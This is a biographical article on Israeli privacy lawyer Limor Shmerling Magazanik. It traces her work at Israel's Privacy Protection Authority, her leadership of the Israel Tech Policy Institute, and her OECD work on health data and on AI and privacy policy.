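# Limor Shmerling Magazanik: a professional biography

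## Legal training and a decade at Israel's privacy regulator

Limor Shmerling Magazanik is an Israeli lawyer who works on privacy and data policy. She spent about ten years, until 2018, at Israel's privacy regulator, the Privacy Protection Authority (PPA), part of the Ministry of Justice. From 2018 to 2022 she led the Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI), a think tank in Tel Aviv. She then joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. *Limor Shmerling Magazanik* (2025), a conference biography, lists her as a senior policy analyst there.

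### Education and early work

Shmerling Magazanik earned a bachelor's in law (LL.B.), a master's in public law (LL.M.) and a master's in literature with a focus on women and gender, all at Tel Aviv University. The fullest account of her degrees is in Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, a staff biography from after her time there. She also holds three certificates from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which sets exams for people in the field. The CIPP/E covers European data protection law, the CIPP/US American privacy law, and the CIPM the running of a privacy programme inside an organisation. IAPP's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik, CIPP/E, CIPP/US, CIPM* lists all three next to her OECD affiliation.

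Before she worked on privacy, she was a judicial clerk. She also practised corporate, property and banking law and managed products and projects in the Israeli high-tech industry, according to Cyber Week's *Limor Shmerling* (2017), a speaker's page for a conference at Tel Aviv University. She then became adviser and legal secretary to the Council for Cable and Satellite Broadcasting, a regulator at the Ministry of Communications, before joining the privacy authority.

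None of these biographies gives dates for her early jobs. The first firm date is 20 November 2018, when the Future of Privacy Forum's press release *Limor Shmerling Magazanik Joins Israel Tech Policy Institute as Managing Director* (2018) described her service at the authority as "a decade", so she would have started there in about 2008. The release also lists her as an adjunct lecturer at the law faculty of the Hebrew University and the law school of IDC Herzliya.

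Future of Privacy Forum's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, a later staff page, repeats most of the institute's biography word for word, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence. Official papers also cover her years at the regulator, and in places they correct the biographies.

### The law and the regulator

Israel's Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 made an infringement of privacy a civil wrong and, under certain conditions, a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. It binds both public and private bodies. Its chapter on databases gives a Registrar of Databases the power to supervise them, as the State of Israel's *Report on Developments in the Privacy and Personal Data Protection Regime* (2017) explains.

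In January 2006 the government combined this registrar with two others, one for companies that certify electronic signatures and one for credit data services, in a new authority. The history is in the State Comptroller of Israel's 2019 audit of how the state protects privacy in databases, *היבטים בהגנה על הפרטיות במאגרי מידע*. In English the new body was called the Israeli Law, Information and Technology Authority, or ILITA. The government changed its Hebrew name on 28 June 2012, and the press uses the acronym RAMOT for that name. On 7 September 2017 the government gave it its present name, the Privacy Protection Authority. Sources therefore give several names for Shmerling Magazanik's employer, all referring to the same office. The office was small, spending about NIS 10.7 million in 2016 and employing about 40 people in 2018.

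Much of its work was clerical. Anyone who ran a database that met certain criteria had to register it, and failure to do so was a criminal offence. The register was meant to let people find out who held information about them and to let the state supervise the holders. In 2014 the State Comptroller, Joseph Shapira, published a severe audit of the register. According to a summary by law.co.il, an Israeli legal website, owners had registered only a negligible share of the databases that the law covered. Officials typically registered a database without checking whether its owner met the law's security requirements, so an entry could mislead the public into thinking that somebody had checked. A committee under the deputy attorney general had recommended narrowing the duty to register as early as 2007, and ILITA itself had repeatedly tried to abolish registration. Meanwhile, ILITA had to use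 resources on the register that it could have used for supervision.

Little had changed when the Comptroller's staff returned in 2018. The register then held about 16,600 databases, but the authority estimated that hundreds of thousands should have been in it. The duty to register databases was narrowed only by the 2024 reform of the privacy law, which took effect in August 2025.

The authority's fines were also weak. On 1 June 2010 its representative asked a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to raise them, citing a NIS 3,000 fine on Bank Leumi. The representative said that sum did not make it worthwhile for the bank to have an intern in its legal department pick up a pen. IAPP reported that year that the committee had agreed to new ceilings of NIS 5,000 (about $1,300) for an offence by an individual and NIS 25,000 (about $6,500) for one by a corporation. Nine years later the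 State Comptroller of Israel still considered such sums no deterrent to large organisations. The registrar seldom imposed the fines, partly because an offender could ask for a trial, which turned a quick administrative penalty into a criminal case.

The ceilings applied to each offence, so a case with many offences could still end in a substantial fine. In 2010 ILITA fined M.N.R. Information Systems, a company that served debt collectors, NIS 258,000, about $67,000 at the time. M.N.R. had sold about 80 customers a software component and a file of personal information on most of Israel's citizens. A user could map family relations from the file, which included dates of birth, contact details and parents' identity numbers. Dozens of the customers were law firms, according to Omer Tene's *Israel's Privacy Regulator Imposes a $70,000 Fine for Illegal Trading*. For the first time ILITA obtained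 a search warrant and an order to seize a company's computers. IAPP's account does not mention Shmerling Magazanik, and there is no basis for crediting her with the case, because that June another official, whom the representative called Rivki, headed the authority's department for registration and supervision.

These weaknesses also mattered outside Israel. On 31 January 2011 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Israel, finding that the country protected personal data well enough for data to flow there from the EU without extra safeguards. The decision is valuable to Israeli companies that process Europeans' data. According to the State Comptroller of Israel, the Commission acted partly because it expected Israel to carry out the 2007 committee's recommendations, which included stronger enforcement powers. In 2018 Israel had still not carried out most of them.

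In January 2017 the Commission asked what had changed since its decision. Israel replied with the June 2017 report and then a longer one, the Ministry of Justice's *Report on Developments in the Privacy and Personal Data Protection Regime* (2019). Both are useful sources on the authority's work, but Israel wrote them to persuade the Commission to keep the decision in force. The EU reaffirmed the decision in January 2024, according to Israeli guidance quoted in *Israel*, a Library of Congress legal notice from November 2025.

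### Director of Licensing and Inspection

The first of Shmerling Magazanik's two known posts was Director of Licensing and Inspection. According to Cyber Week, she managed ILITA's regulation and administrative enforcement over the private and public sectors. Administrative enforcement means the inspections, orders and fines that a regulator can use itself, without a criminal prosecution. Until 2017, the authority had only two other departments, one that handled criminal investigations and a legal department.

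The regulator's powers went beyond fines. Inspectors could demand documents, enter and search premises where a database was operating, and seize objects. The registrar could suspend or cancel a database's registration, and the owner then had to stop using the database.

A 2016 case illustrates how these tools worked together. ILITA found a company that had combined a stolen copy of the population registry with telephone directories, official statistics and the voter data that parties receive before elections. More than 1,000 customers, including banks, insurers and charities, had bought the combined data. Inspectors searched four sites at once and seized records of orders and payments. ILITA then cancelled the database's registration and told the customers to delete the data and sign an affidavit that they had done so. It checked some of them, found one that had kept the data, and fined it.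 The State of Israel report credits the authority without naming any official, and Shmerling Magazanik had changed posts by 2016, so her role in the case is unknown.

Her department also had duties that came from the 2006 merger. Under a 2001 law, it licensed the companies that certify the identity of people who use electronic signatures. The Israel Tech Policy Institute says she was also responsible for enforcing "the Credit Data law". For most of her time at the authority, the credit data law in force was the one from 2002. A second law, passed in 2016, took effect only in October 2018 and gave supervision to the central bank from 2019.

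It is unclear how long she held the post. The biographies mention two directorships and a decade at the authority, which suggests that the first directorship began in about 2008, but Rivki was in charge of registration and supervision in June 2010. If this was the same department under an earlier name, which seems likely, Shmerling Magazanik took it over later and did something else at the authority first. She had left the post by November 2016. The 2025 conference biography inaccurately shortens her title to "director of enforcement", and in 2017 the authority had an enforcement department with a different head.

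There is no published measure of her own department's results, but the State Comptroller of Israel found that the authority's overall enforcement actions had fallen over the decade. They rose towards its end, but not to the level of 2008 and 2009, although the enforcement staff had as much as doubled. The auditors also criticised the authority for having no settled enforcement policy. Parliament and the ministries are partly to blame, because they had been debating a bill to strengthen its powers since 2011 without passing it.

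### Director of Strategic Alliances

In 2016 ILITA reorganised itself and created two departments, one for innovation and policy development and one for "strategic alliances". Shmerling Magazanik became head of the second. In Hebrew, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 284 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2016), the minutes of a committee session on 14 November of that year, lists her as director of the department of public and government relations. Both names refer to the same department, since Alon Bachar, the head of the authority, told the same committee a year later that the two new departments were one for innovation and policy development and one for public and government relations.

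The best description of the department's purpose is Bachar's, in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 482 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2017), the minutes of a meeting on 12 November. The department was to make people aware of their right to privacy through the press, social media and schools. It was also to publish what the authority enforced and which areas it was examining, which Bachar admitted had not been clear before. Finally, it was to connect the authority with other regulators because, Bachar said, privacy now overlapped so closely with consumer protection and competition law that no regulator could deal with large internet companies alone.

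The State of Israel report adds the aim of building a trained community of data protection experts across the economy. Shmerling Magazanik founded something similar within government, a Data Protection Forum for the civil service, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute. The institute does not say which of her two posts she held at the time.

Her job included relations with parliament, and according to the institute's biography she testified before its committees. The minutes confirm that she attended a session in November 2016 on an order on electronic signatures, a subject from her earlier post, and another in November 2017 with Bachar, who presented the authority's annual report for 2016. She also represented the authority in joint enforcement work with other countries, a field she returned to at the OECD. When she was appointed to ITPI, Tene, who co-founded it, said she had "coordinated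 extensively with European data protection regulators". This is praise from a new employer, but it is consistent with the period, when Israel was defending its adequacy status.

### Government committees

The Israel Tech Policy Institute's biography of Shmerling Magazanik lists four further roles on government bodies, without dates. She was a founding member of the Government Cloud Computing Committee. She also sat on the committee that oversaw the smart identity card and biometric identification project, on a committee of inquiry into competition in the financial sector, and on the advisory board to the supervisor of credit data bureaus at the Bank of Israel.

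The government's 2017 report shows what the authority wanted in three of these areas, again without naming individuals. ILITA had argued for privacy safeguards on biometrics since before the legislation, and it said its gains included a risk assessment, statutory limits on purpose, a data protection officer and a dedicated supervisor.

The competition committee, which appears to be the one mentioned in the biography, wanted banks to give comparison services access to customers' accounts, with the customers' consent, so that people could find better deals. ILITA explained the privacy implications to the committee. For the credit data project, ILITA advised on who should hold the new central database and pressed for strong security. The government credits ILITA with the law's requirement that the project have a data protection officer.

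### The 20,000 exposures

Shmerling Magazanik's best-known statement for the authority concerns personal data that companies had left open on the internet. In *Gov’t identifies 20,000 online privacy violations*, the Jerusalem Post reporter Yonah Jeremy Bob wrote that the authority had discovered some 20,000 violations by a wide range of companies, including law firms and psychology clinics. The exposed data could include medical information, psychological diagnoses and social workers' evaluations of children. Officials had found it through routine online checks.

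Shmerling Magazanik, whose name the paper spelled "Schmerling-Mageznick", blamed negligence. A hacker has to invest time and resources to get at someone's data, but here companies, the great majority of them small or medium-sized, had put their clients' information online without thinking about the consequences or paying for security. "Imagine having a company with no door, no lock and no guard," she told Bob. She also attributed the problem to the internet's origins, saying that the people who built it did so in good faith as an open world and did not think beforehand about protection.

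Cases in the State of Israel report support what she said. Searching Google for a Labor Party member's name brought up a file on an affiliated association's website with thousands of records on party members. A company that assessed children had security failings in systems that held details of learning disabilities and families in distress. A flaw in an adoption charity's server leaked data on adopted children. When the charity responded slowly, inspectors raided its offices and ILITA suspended its database until it had fixed the faults.

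The figure of 20,000 is the authority's own count, and it is not clear whether a "violation" is a file, a record or a person. Bob reports fines of up to NIS 25,000, the legal maximum for a company, but not how many companies paid one. The State Comptroller of Israel pointed out that the authority could not impose an administrative fine for a breach of the duty to secure a database, so the fines were presumably for some other breach by the same companies.

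The paper uses the name RAMOT, which was official from June 2012 to September 2017, so the interview took place in that period. It was probably shortly before the spring of 2017. Bob describes the authority as working with the Knesset on new privacy regulations, and data security regulations passed that spring. In June 2017 the government described the same online checks to the European Commission and said that ILITA had publicised its actions in the media as a deterrent. The exact date is uncertain because the article says only "Tuesday".

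Bob also wrongly calls Shmerling Magazanik the head of RAMOT. The Knesset minutes of November 2016 list her as director of one department, the Cyber Week page of June 2017 as Director of Strategic Alliances, and the Knesset minutes of November 2017 as a department director, with Bachar as head of the authority. Yoram Hacohen was an earlier head (Dan Or-Hof, 2009). The mistake is understandable, because the paper took the whole authority for a "department" of the Justice Ministry, and she did run a department inside it.

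## Leading the Israel Tech Policy Institute, 2018 to 2022

The Israel Tech Policy Institute opened in June 2018 as the first regional office of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington, DC, that works on privacy and technology policy. Jules Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, founded the institute with Omer Tene, an Israeli law professor who was also a vice president of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. According to FPF's launch notice, *FPF Launches Israel Tech Policy Institute*, the institute would lead policy discussions and support research on privacy, cybersecurity and the ethical use of technology.

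Polonetsky saw Israel as "in many ways a bridge between the U.S. and Europe", Chiavetta reported in the IAPP article *FPF launches Israel Tech Policy Institute*. The country had a national privacy law and an EU adequacy decision, and many companies there were trying out new business models in AI and advertising. He planned about a dozen events a year, along with white papers and guides to good practice. More than 200 multinational companies supported FPF, as did public and private research foundations, according to Sivan Tamir's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020), which the institute published.

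The privacy regulator was involved with the institute from the start. Its head, Alon Bachar, helped open the institute's workshop on 18 June 2018, and the regulator organised a session there on privacy technology. Shmerling Magazanik, who still worked for the regulator, spoke on a panel about connected cars with people from Intel, the mapping company HERE and the Israeli startup Otonomo. The programme, Israel Tech Policy Institute's *From Local to Global* (2018), gives the panel's subject as rules that would let autonomous vehicles onto the roads quickly.

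### Appointment

FPF announced on 20 November 2018 that she would be the institute's managing director and a senior fellow of FPF. She was to run the institute day to day, direct its policy agenda, bring together officials, academics and business leaders, and handle communications with the public and the advisory board.

Both founders explained the appointment in the Future of Privacy Forum release. Polonetsky praised her record of bringing together senior people from government, universities, civil society and business. Tene expected her to connect regulators and policymakers with innovators "from Tel Aviv to Silicon Valley". Their reasons concerned her contacts more than legal scholarship, which suited a job that consisted largely of bringing people together.

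The agenda for 2019 covered data protection law, the digital economy, privacy technologies, smart cities and connected transport. Shmerling Magazanik said in the release that Israel could lead in developing technologies that enhance privacy.

### Views in the 2019 interview

Her fullest statement of her views from this period is *The Israel Tech Policy Institute*, an interview for the Future of Privacy Forum's tenth anniversary. The interview is undated, but she mentions a general election "in 2 weeks". Israel voted on 9 April 2019, so the interview took place in late March.

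She began by explaining that Israel had one national privacy law and one authority to enforce it, while the United States had only a patchwork of state laws and federal agencies. She dated Israel's adequacy decision to 2010, but a later paper from her institute, Dvash (2022), dates it to 2011.

Israeli law was nevertheless behind the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since May 2018. She named three things that the GDPR had and Israeli law lacked:

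- a "right to be forgotten", which lets people have data about them deleted in certain cases
- data portability, the right to take one's data from one service to another
- stronger enforcement powers

While legislators in both countries worked on this, she wanted companies to adopt ethical codes stricter than the law, especially in the United States, where the law was uncertain.

The proposal's weakness is that the small and medium-sized companies she had earlier blamed for leaving personal data open on the internet are the least likely to sign up to a voluntary code. Large companies with privacy departments, which FPF mostly dealt with, might sign up. But she offered the codes as a stopgap, and the institute later asked for binding legislation.

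She also drew on her years with the credit bureaus and the Bank of Israel. She said that in the United States the private sector had built the credit bureaus before anyone gave privacy enough attention, and that many consumer protection laws did not cover financial institutions.

Her near-term plan was to work on open data for AI development, especially the safe use of health data for research. On 6 January 2020, the institute followed up with a letter to the Ministry of Health about draft patients' rights regulations meant to balance research against privacy. It used "privacy by design", a method that builds protection into a system from the beginning, according to Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Patient Rights Regulations Memorandum* (2020). A workshop with the OECD a year later also covered health data.

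### The Privacy Tech Alliance

On 25 June 2019, FPF and the institute launched the Privacy Tech Alliance in Tel Aviv. The group was for startups and academics developing privacy technology, companies and public agencies that might use it, and investors. Members were to define the sector, promote the use of its products and help researchers and startups find partners and money. Shmerling Magazanik was to manage the alliance under an advisory board, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Tech Alliance Promotes Innovative Privacy Technologies* (2019).

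The products ranged from software that maps where an organisation keeps personal data to homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. Polonetsky gave the example of tools that help a company respond when people ask for the data it holds about them. Without such a tool, someone has to search each of the company's systems.

Shmerling Magazanik told IAPP (2019) that regulation had become too complicated for people to manage privacy risks by hand or with simple software. She wanted the group to look at research and development in digital health, smart cities, transport and education. She also mentioned monthly roundtables, a possible annual conference and perhaps a website to match members with each other.

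Her argument is reasonable, but it was also good for the members' business. Eleven companies had joined the advisory board by the launch, including BigID, OneTrust and TrustArc, which sell privacy software. The alliance's stated purpose was to promote the market for such products. Polonetsky also wanted it to help non-profits, school districts and startups, since most existing products were for large enterprises.

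It is less clear whose idea the alliance was. The Israel Tech Policy Institute biography credits Shmerling Magazanik with having "initiated the founding". But IAPP reported at the launch that FPF and the institute had been considering such a group for more than a year, so the idea predates her arrival. Polonetsky said the idea had come a little too early, when companies were busy preparing for the GDPR. Shmerling Magazanik probably turned an existing plan into a working group.

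### Algorithms in welfare services

The institute's paper on algorithms in welfare came out in Hebrew in December 2020. Tamir, a senior researcher at the institute who specialises in law and bioethics, wrote it, and Shmerling Magazanik is credited as a contributor to the writing. The institute produced it with Joint-Elka, part of the welfare organisation Joint Israel, which works on improving public services.

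Its subject is algorithmic decision-making, in which systems analyse data about a person and then either advise an official or make the decision themselves. Welfare services use these systems mainly in benefits, to help determine who is entitled to a payment and to detect fraud, and in work with children and other people at risk, to flag possible abuse or identify families for early intervention. Tamir describes attempts in Britain, Denmark and the United States that had mixed results.

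The possible gains include faster service, less work for social workers and earlier help for people in danger. Tamir weighs these gains against the risks to dignity, autonomy, privacy, equality and fair procedure. Someone who loses a benefit may be unable to find out why, because the system's reasoning is opaque, and may struggle to prove that the system caused the loss. If a private company built the system, it can also be hard to establish who is responsible.

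Most of the recommendations follow the order in which an agency would introduce such a system. Before adopting one, the agency should compare it with the existing human process and count the cost of training, maintenance and mistakes as well as the price. It should be able to show that the effect on welfare clients would be proportionate. It should also test the algorithm for fairness, for example by having outside experts look for bias.

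At the design stage, Tamir prefers that the state develop the system itself, or at least take a large part in the work, and that it consult social workers and their clients. People who cannot use a digital service should have another way to get it. A numerical risk score from the system looks authoritative, so an official may assume it measures the danger more accurately than a person could. A written report that raises an alert leaves the official more room for judgement.

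Once the system is running, a human should remain involved and responsible, and the agency should check its performance. Clients should be able to appeal, and the agency should tell them how. Tamir also wants the government to decide which kinds of system may make decisions and which may only support them.

These are practical safeguards, and the advice on risk scores is particularly useful because agencies can easily act on it. The general argument is less consistent. The English abstract of the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* treats the arrival of AI in government services as inevitable, but the first recommendations only make sense if an agency is free to decide against it. The abstract also lists objectivity and neutrality among the benefits and bias among the difficulties. A system trained on biased records would not be neutral, so that benefit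 depends on first correcting the bias.

### Reform of the privacy law

In late 2020, the Ministry of Justice asked the public how it should amend the Protection of Privacy Law. Topics included the principles of data processing, the regulator's powers and independence, special groups such as minors, and whether to abolish the duty to register databases. Mondaq's *Call for Submissions Amendments to the Privacy Protection Law* gave the deadline as 13 December. The Israel Tech Policy Institute says it filed its response on 21 December, so the ministry may have extended the deadline.

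As managing director, Shmerling Magazanik submitted the response with the institute's detailed recommendations. It is uncertain whether she wrote all of it. *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill (Amendment 14), 2021* (Dvash, 2021) is the source for her part and also explains the institute's position on the bill that the cabinet approved on 7 November 2021.

Rivki Dvash, a senior fellow at the institute, had coordinated the government team that recommended reform in 2007 and had drafted its report. Dvash may also be the official called Rivki who headed registration and supervision at the regulator in 2010, but the only evidence is the matching first name.

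The institute considered reform urgent because the old law gave Israelis too little protection for data that the government and companies held about them, and put Israeli businesses at a disadvantage. Those businesses needed to meet international standards to exchange personal data with other countries.

Dvash had two main objections to the bill, however. The first was that it still required registration, though for fewer databases. Europe had abolished registration because it was a burden with little benefit, but officials at the Privacy Protection Authority wanted to keep it for very large databases. Dvash pointed out that a register of the country's largest and most sensitive databases would help criminals find targets.

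The second objection concerned criminal investigations. The bill would have let the authority's investigators question and detain suspects, seize objects and wear a uniform, as long as it did not look like a police uniform. Dvash suggested the authority might keep to administrative enforcement and leave criminal cases to bodies that specialise in them. Several of the new offences did not require criminal intent, so a negligent act could have led to prison.

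The Knesset passed the reform on 5 August 2024 as Amendment 13, and it came into force on 14 August 2025. The 2021 bill was numbered Amendment 14. DataGuidance still used that number for a measure with much the same contents as the final law, so the bill was probably renumbered before it passed.

The institute got part of what it wanted on registration. The table compares the law that passed with the old rules and the 2021 bill as Dvash described them.

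| Type of database | Old law | 2021 bill | Amendment 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by a public body | Register all | Register if it covers over 100,000 people | Register all, except those only about the body's own employees |
| Mainly for selling data or direct mail | Register all used for direct mail | Register if it covers over 100,000 people | Register if it covers over 10,000 people |
| Other databases with especially sensitive data | Register all | Register if it covers over 500,000 people; notify the regulator from 100,000 | No registration; notify the regulator if it covers over 100,000 people |

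Most private organisations therefore no longer have to register anything, which is close to the institute's position. The final law is stricter for public bodies and data traders than the bill Dvash criticised.

Dvash (2024), in *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law*, gives the example of a civil servant who is organising an awareness day for people with special needs and wants to put the participants' details in an Excel table. The table counts as a public body's database, so the civil servant has to apply to register it, and then wait for permission or for 60 days to pass before using it.

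Enforcement changed much more. According to the Library of Congress, the authority's independent status is now set by statute instead of government decisions. Banks, insurers, hospitals and many other organisations must appoint a data protection officer. Courts can award up to NIS 10,000 without proof of harm for certain breaches of the data protection rules, and people have seven years to sue instead of two. Dvash expects more lawsuits as a result. Before the change, damages without proof of harm were available only for classic invasions of privacy. An institute review of ten years of privacy judgments had found that all but one of the plaintiffs in 293 cases asked for them.

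The authority can now also impose fines for breaches of the data security regulations. On 21 July 2026 it fined a health maintenance organisation NIS 256,000, about $83,000, for not reporting a security incident in time. This was the first such fine for failing to report a breach, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *Israel Issues First-of-Its-Kind Administrative Fine for Failure to Report*. The fine was about ten times the previous maximum for a single offence by a corporation.

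Amendment 13 dealt with one of the three gaps that Shmerling Magazanik had named in 2019, enforcement. It did not add the right to be forgotten and other modern rights, legal grounds for processing data other than informed consent, or the principle that an organisation should collect no more data than it needs, as the law firm Pearl Cohen points out in *The Knesset Enacts a Comprehensive Amendment to the Privacy Protection Law*. Ben Israel (2025) expected the next phase of the reform to cover legal grounds and a right of erasure. In March 2026 the Israel Democracy Institute was still publishing on the amendment's shortcomings, in Aridor Hershkovitz's *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* (2026).

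Some people in Israel already have wider rights under regulations from 2023, which the Knesset approved to keep the EU's adequacy decision. The regulations apply to any database that contains data from the European Economic Area and protect everyone in it, including Israelis. The EU reaffirmed the decision seven months before Amendment 13 passed. The institute had been right that trade with Europe would push Israel to change its rules, but the narrower regulations were enough to allow data transfers from Europe to continue.

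There is no evidence that the institute's submission or review changed the text of Amendment 13. The amendment's main ideas went back to the 2007 team, and the government had introduced enforcement bills in 2011 and 2018, before Shmerling Magazanik joined the institute. Both bills passed a first reading and then stalled. Dvash blames political instability for the delay.

### Other roles and departure

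She also wrote shorter pieces, including a joint account of a May 2021 institute event on the EU's data strategy. The institute's work included *Supporting health innovation with fair information practice principles* and comments on a draft law that would have authorised the police to use cameras that recognise faces and licence plates.

While she led the institute, Shmerling Magazanik kept her adjunct posts at the Hebrew University and IDC Herzliya. The biographies do not list the courses she taught. The Milken Innovation Center, an Israeli research centre, listed her as a research advisor. Forbes named her one of the world's top 50 women in tech in 2018, according to the institute's biography.

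That biography also says that she "will be starting this year" as a visiting scholar at Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy. It calls her the institute's former managing director, so "this year" was probably 2022 or soon afterwards. Confirmation from Duke is still needed to establish that she took up the position.

The institute gives 2022 as her last year as managing director but doesn't give the month. She was probably still there in the summer, because a roundtable with her as managing director appears above an event from 27 June 2022 in a list of notices that runs from newest to oldest. The list includes FPF Israel's *FPF-Israel Annual recap* (2024).

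## Work for the OECD and the current position

Shmerling Magazanik worked with the OECD before she joined its staff. Her Israel Tech Policy Institute biography lists her as a member of the OECD's Data Governance Expert Group, but it doesn't give dates or describe the group's work. The biography seems to be older than the OECD's Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy, which dates from 2024, so the two groups are probably different.

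The evidence is much better for a workshop on health data that the OECD, Israel's Ministry of Health and the institute held online on 19 and 20 January 2021.

### The workshop on health data

The workshop dealt with the secondary use of health data, meaning the use of patient records for purposes other than the patient's own care. The OECD's *We have a lot of valuable health data* (2025) gives the example of researchers who want to look for early signs of liver cancer in the results of thousands of blood tests that were done to treat patients. Asking every patient again for each new study is often impractical, so governments have to decide when researchers may use the records without asking.

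The OECD already had a standard on this, the Recommendation on Health Data Governance. Its council adopted it on 13 December 2016 and health ministers welcomed it in January 2017, according to the OECD's *Health Data Governance for the Digital Age*. The later date is presumably why the workshop papers call it the 2017 Recommendation. The Recommendation encourages countries to make health data available for research in the public interest while protecting privacy. The workshop's organisers wanted to learn how countries were putting it into practice and to contribute to a review of the OECD's privacy guidelines.

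To prepare the delegates, the institute and the Future of Privacy Forum compared the law in Australia, England, Finland, France, India, Ireland, Israel and the United States. Shmerling Magazanik edited the survey, Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Using Health Data for Research* (2021). It found that these legal systems essentially allow researchers to use patient data on similar conditions, which Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Event Recap* lists:

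- an ethics board reviews the research
- the data go through proper de-identification, which removes or replaces details, such as names, that reveal whose records they are
- further administrative, technical and contractual safeguards apply

*Supporting Health Innovation with Fair Information Practice Principles* (Shmerling Magazanik, 2022) summarised the workshop. Clinical studies typically need the patient's consent. Most countries authorise research on existing records by law instead, and some let patients opt out.

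Workshop participants also heard that, besides being difficult in practice, relying on consent can leave some groups under-represented in a dataset, because people who agree to take part in research may differ from the rest of the population. Those groups then benefit less from the results. This argument is stronger against asking for permission in advance than against an opt-out, which usually loses fewer people.

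France uses an opt-out. Its Health Data Hub, launched in 2019, gives researchers a single point of access to databases that were previously scattered and hard to find. It builds on an administrative database that covers about 99% of the population. A research request goes through three stages:

1. The hub's own staff assess the scientific and ethical case.
2. An independent committee checks that the study is in the public interest, that the method is sound and that the researchers are asking only for data that fit their aim.
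3. The French data protection authority decides whether to authorise the project.

By the time of the report, the hub had launched 27 pilot projects, nine of them on COVID-19, and the authority had approved eight projects. Research groups that follow a method the authority has published can send it a declaration instead of asking for approval.

Finland has one permit authority, Findata, for requests that need data from more than one public register. Findata collects and links the data, then normally lets the researchers analyse them on its own secure system, for a fixed period and a specific purpose. It can link the registers because each Finn has a personal identification code that never changes. Unlike the French hub, Findata does not keep a permanent store of data.

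Both the French and Finnish systems have trouble with research that starts without a question. A participant asked whether researchers could explore the French data for patterns, as people often do with machine learning. The hub replied that this would be problematic because its committee had to check the data against a stated aim. European law also requires data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs, and researchers can't determine that amount until they have a purpose.

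This is a drawback, because machine learning is useful partly for finding connections that nobody thought to look for. The report also covers techniques that reduce the need to hand over real records, including computing on encrypted data and using synthetic data that imitate the statistical patterns of the originals.

### Sharing across borders

The countries' general rules are similar, but the details differ enough to hinder joint research. Countries define personal data and de-identified data differently, so a dataset that is free to use in one country may still fall under privacy law in another. Some also have data localisation laws, which require organisations to keep data inside the country.

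In an OECD survey from 2019 and 2020, half of the countries would approve sharing de-identified national health data with a foreign university, non-profit or government body. This figure is low, given that the data would have no direct identifiers and the recipients would have no obvious commercial motive.

The workshop's priorities for future work included clearer and more compatible rules, and agreement on when the public interest can replace consent. Participants also wanted officials to learn more about privacy technology, since they can't consider it when approving a project if they don't understand it. Another concern was that some researchers could not get data because the holders demanded payment or a share of the credit.

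Many of these problems remained in 2025. According to the OECD, approval for access to health data could involve two or three government bodies and take up to 18 months. Some legal systems still had no public interest basis for using the data, and others defined it poorly. The OECD suggested that countries start with simple measures, such as using the same forms for national approval requests, and prioritise research with low privacy risks and high benefits. A related OECD paper, *Facilitating the secondary use of health data for public interest purposes*, covers the same obstacles. Shmerling Magazanik's job included health data governance by then, but her name does not appear in either text, so there is no basis for crediting her with them.

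### The drafter and the participants

The institute describes the workshop report as "prepared by" Shmerling Magazanik. The OECD credits her more narrowly, saying that she drafted it "based on inputs from workshop experts" and two OECD working parties, and that it summarises the discussions and includes feedback received afterwards. She chose the wording and probably much of the emphasis, but the opinions in the report are not necessarily hers.

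This matters most for the report's boldest idea, that people increasingly see taking part in research as a moral obligation based on solidarity. The idea applies to research on existing records and donated samples, where patients have to do little or nothing and the risk to their health is low. The report presents it as a point raised at the workshop and adds that the law must still protect patients' autonomy and privacy.

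The argument is weaker than it looks, because the main danger in this kind of research isn't to health. The report's introduction lists stigma and discrimination in insurance or employment among the harms that misuse of health data can cause. A patient could reasonably refuse for those reasons, no matter how small the physical risk.

Public support also depends on the question and the country. The report cites a 2017 survey in which 93% of Australians supported using medical records for research, and British surveys in which a high proportion supported sharing patient data where the public would benefit. The OECD's 2025 article reports that trust in data sharing is 88% in Israel but only 55% in the United Kingdom, even with anonymisation.

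The report also divides data protection rules into three generations. The first began with the OECD's 1980 guidelines, and the second with their 2013 revision and the GDPR. The third consists of privacy rules in laws for particular sectors, such as health research, open banking and autonomous vehicles, meant to support innovation for the public good. The summary attributes this division to the workshop, but a later chapter states it directly. It fits Shmerling Magazanik's earlier work on credit data and connected cars, so she may well agree with it.

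At least one passage in the report probably came from her institute. It lists "objectivity and neutrality in decision-making" among the potential benefits of AI in health. A month before the workshop, the institute's paper on welfare algorithms had listed the same potential benefit for government. Tamir, who wrote that paper, appears in the report's acknowledgements.

### Joining the staff

The date Shmerling Magazanik joined the OECD's staff is uncertain. She was still a guest there on 9 May 2022, when she spoke about innovation at a celebration of Israel's independence day. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *OECD marks Israel’s 74 Independence* gives her title as managing director, and she probably still led the institute that summer.

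The earliest firmly dated document that places her on the OECD's staff is *AI, Data Governance and Privacy* (2024), which a committee of member countries approved on 20 June 2024. Its foreword lists her in the Data Governance and Privacy Unit. She therefore joined between the summer of 2022 and June 2024, probably some months before June 2024 because she helped lead the drafting. She gave a talk on American privacy law in Tel Aviv on 5 December 2022, but the IAPP page that lists it doesn't name her employer at the time.

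### The paper on AI and privacy

The foreword to the 2024 paper lists six staff members who led its development and drafting, three from the OECD's AI unit and three, including Shmerling Magazanik, from the privacy unit. They worked with Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris, a major contributor. The Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy also contributed. One of its three co-chairs was Reuven Eidelman of the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority, Shmerling Magazanik's former employer. The foreword does not list who wrote which part.

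The paper starts from the observation that AI policymakers and privacy policymakers mostly work separately. Many in AI policy put innovation first, while privacy specialists tend to be more cautious after decades of applying data protection law. If the two groups don't cooperate as countries pass AI laws, companies could face duplicate or conflicting requirements.

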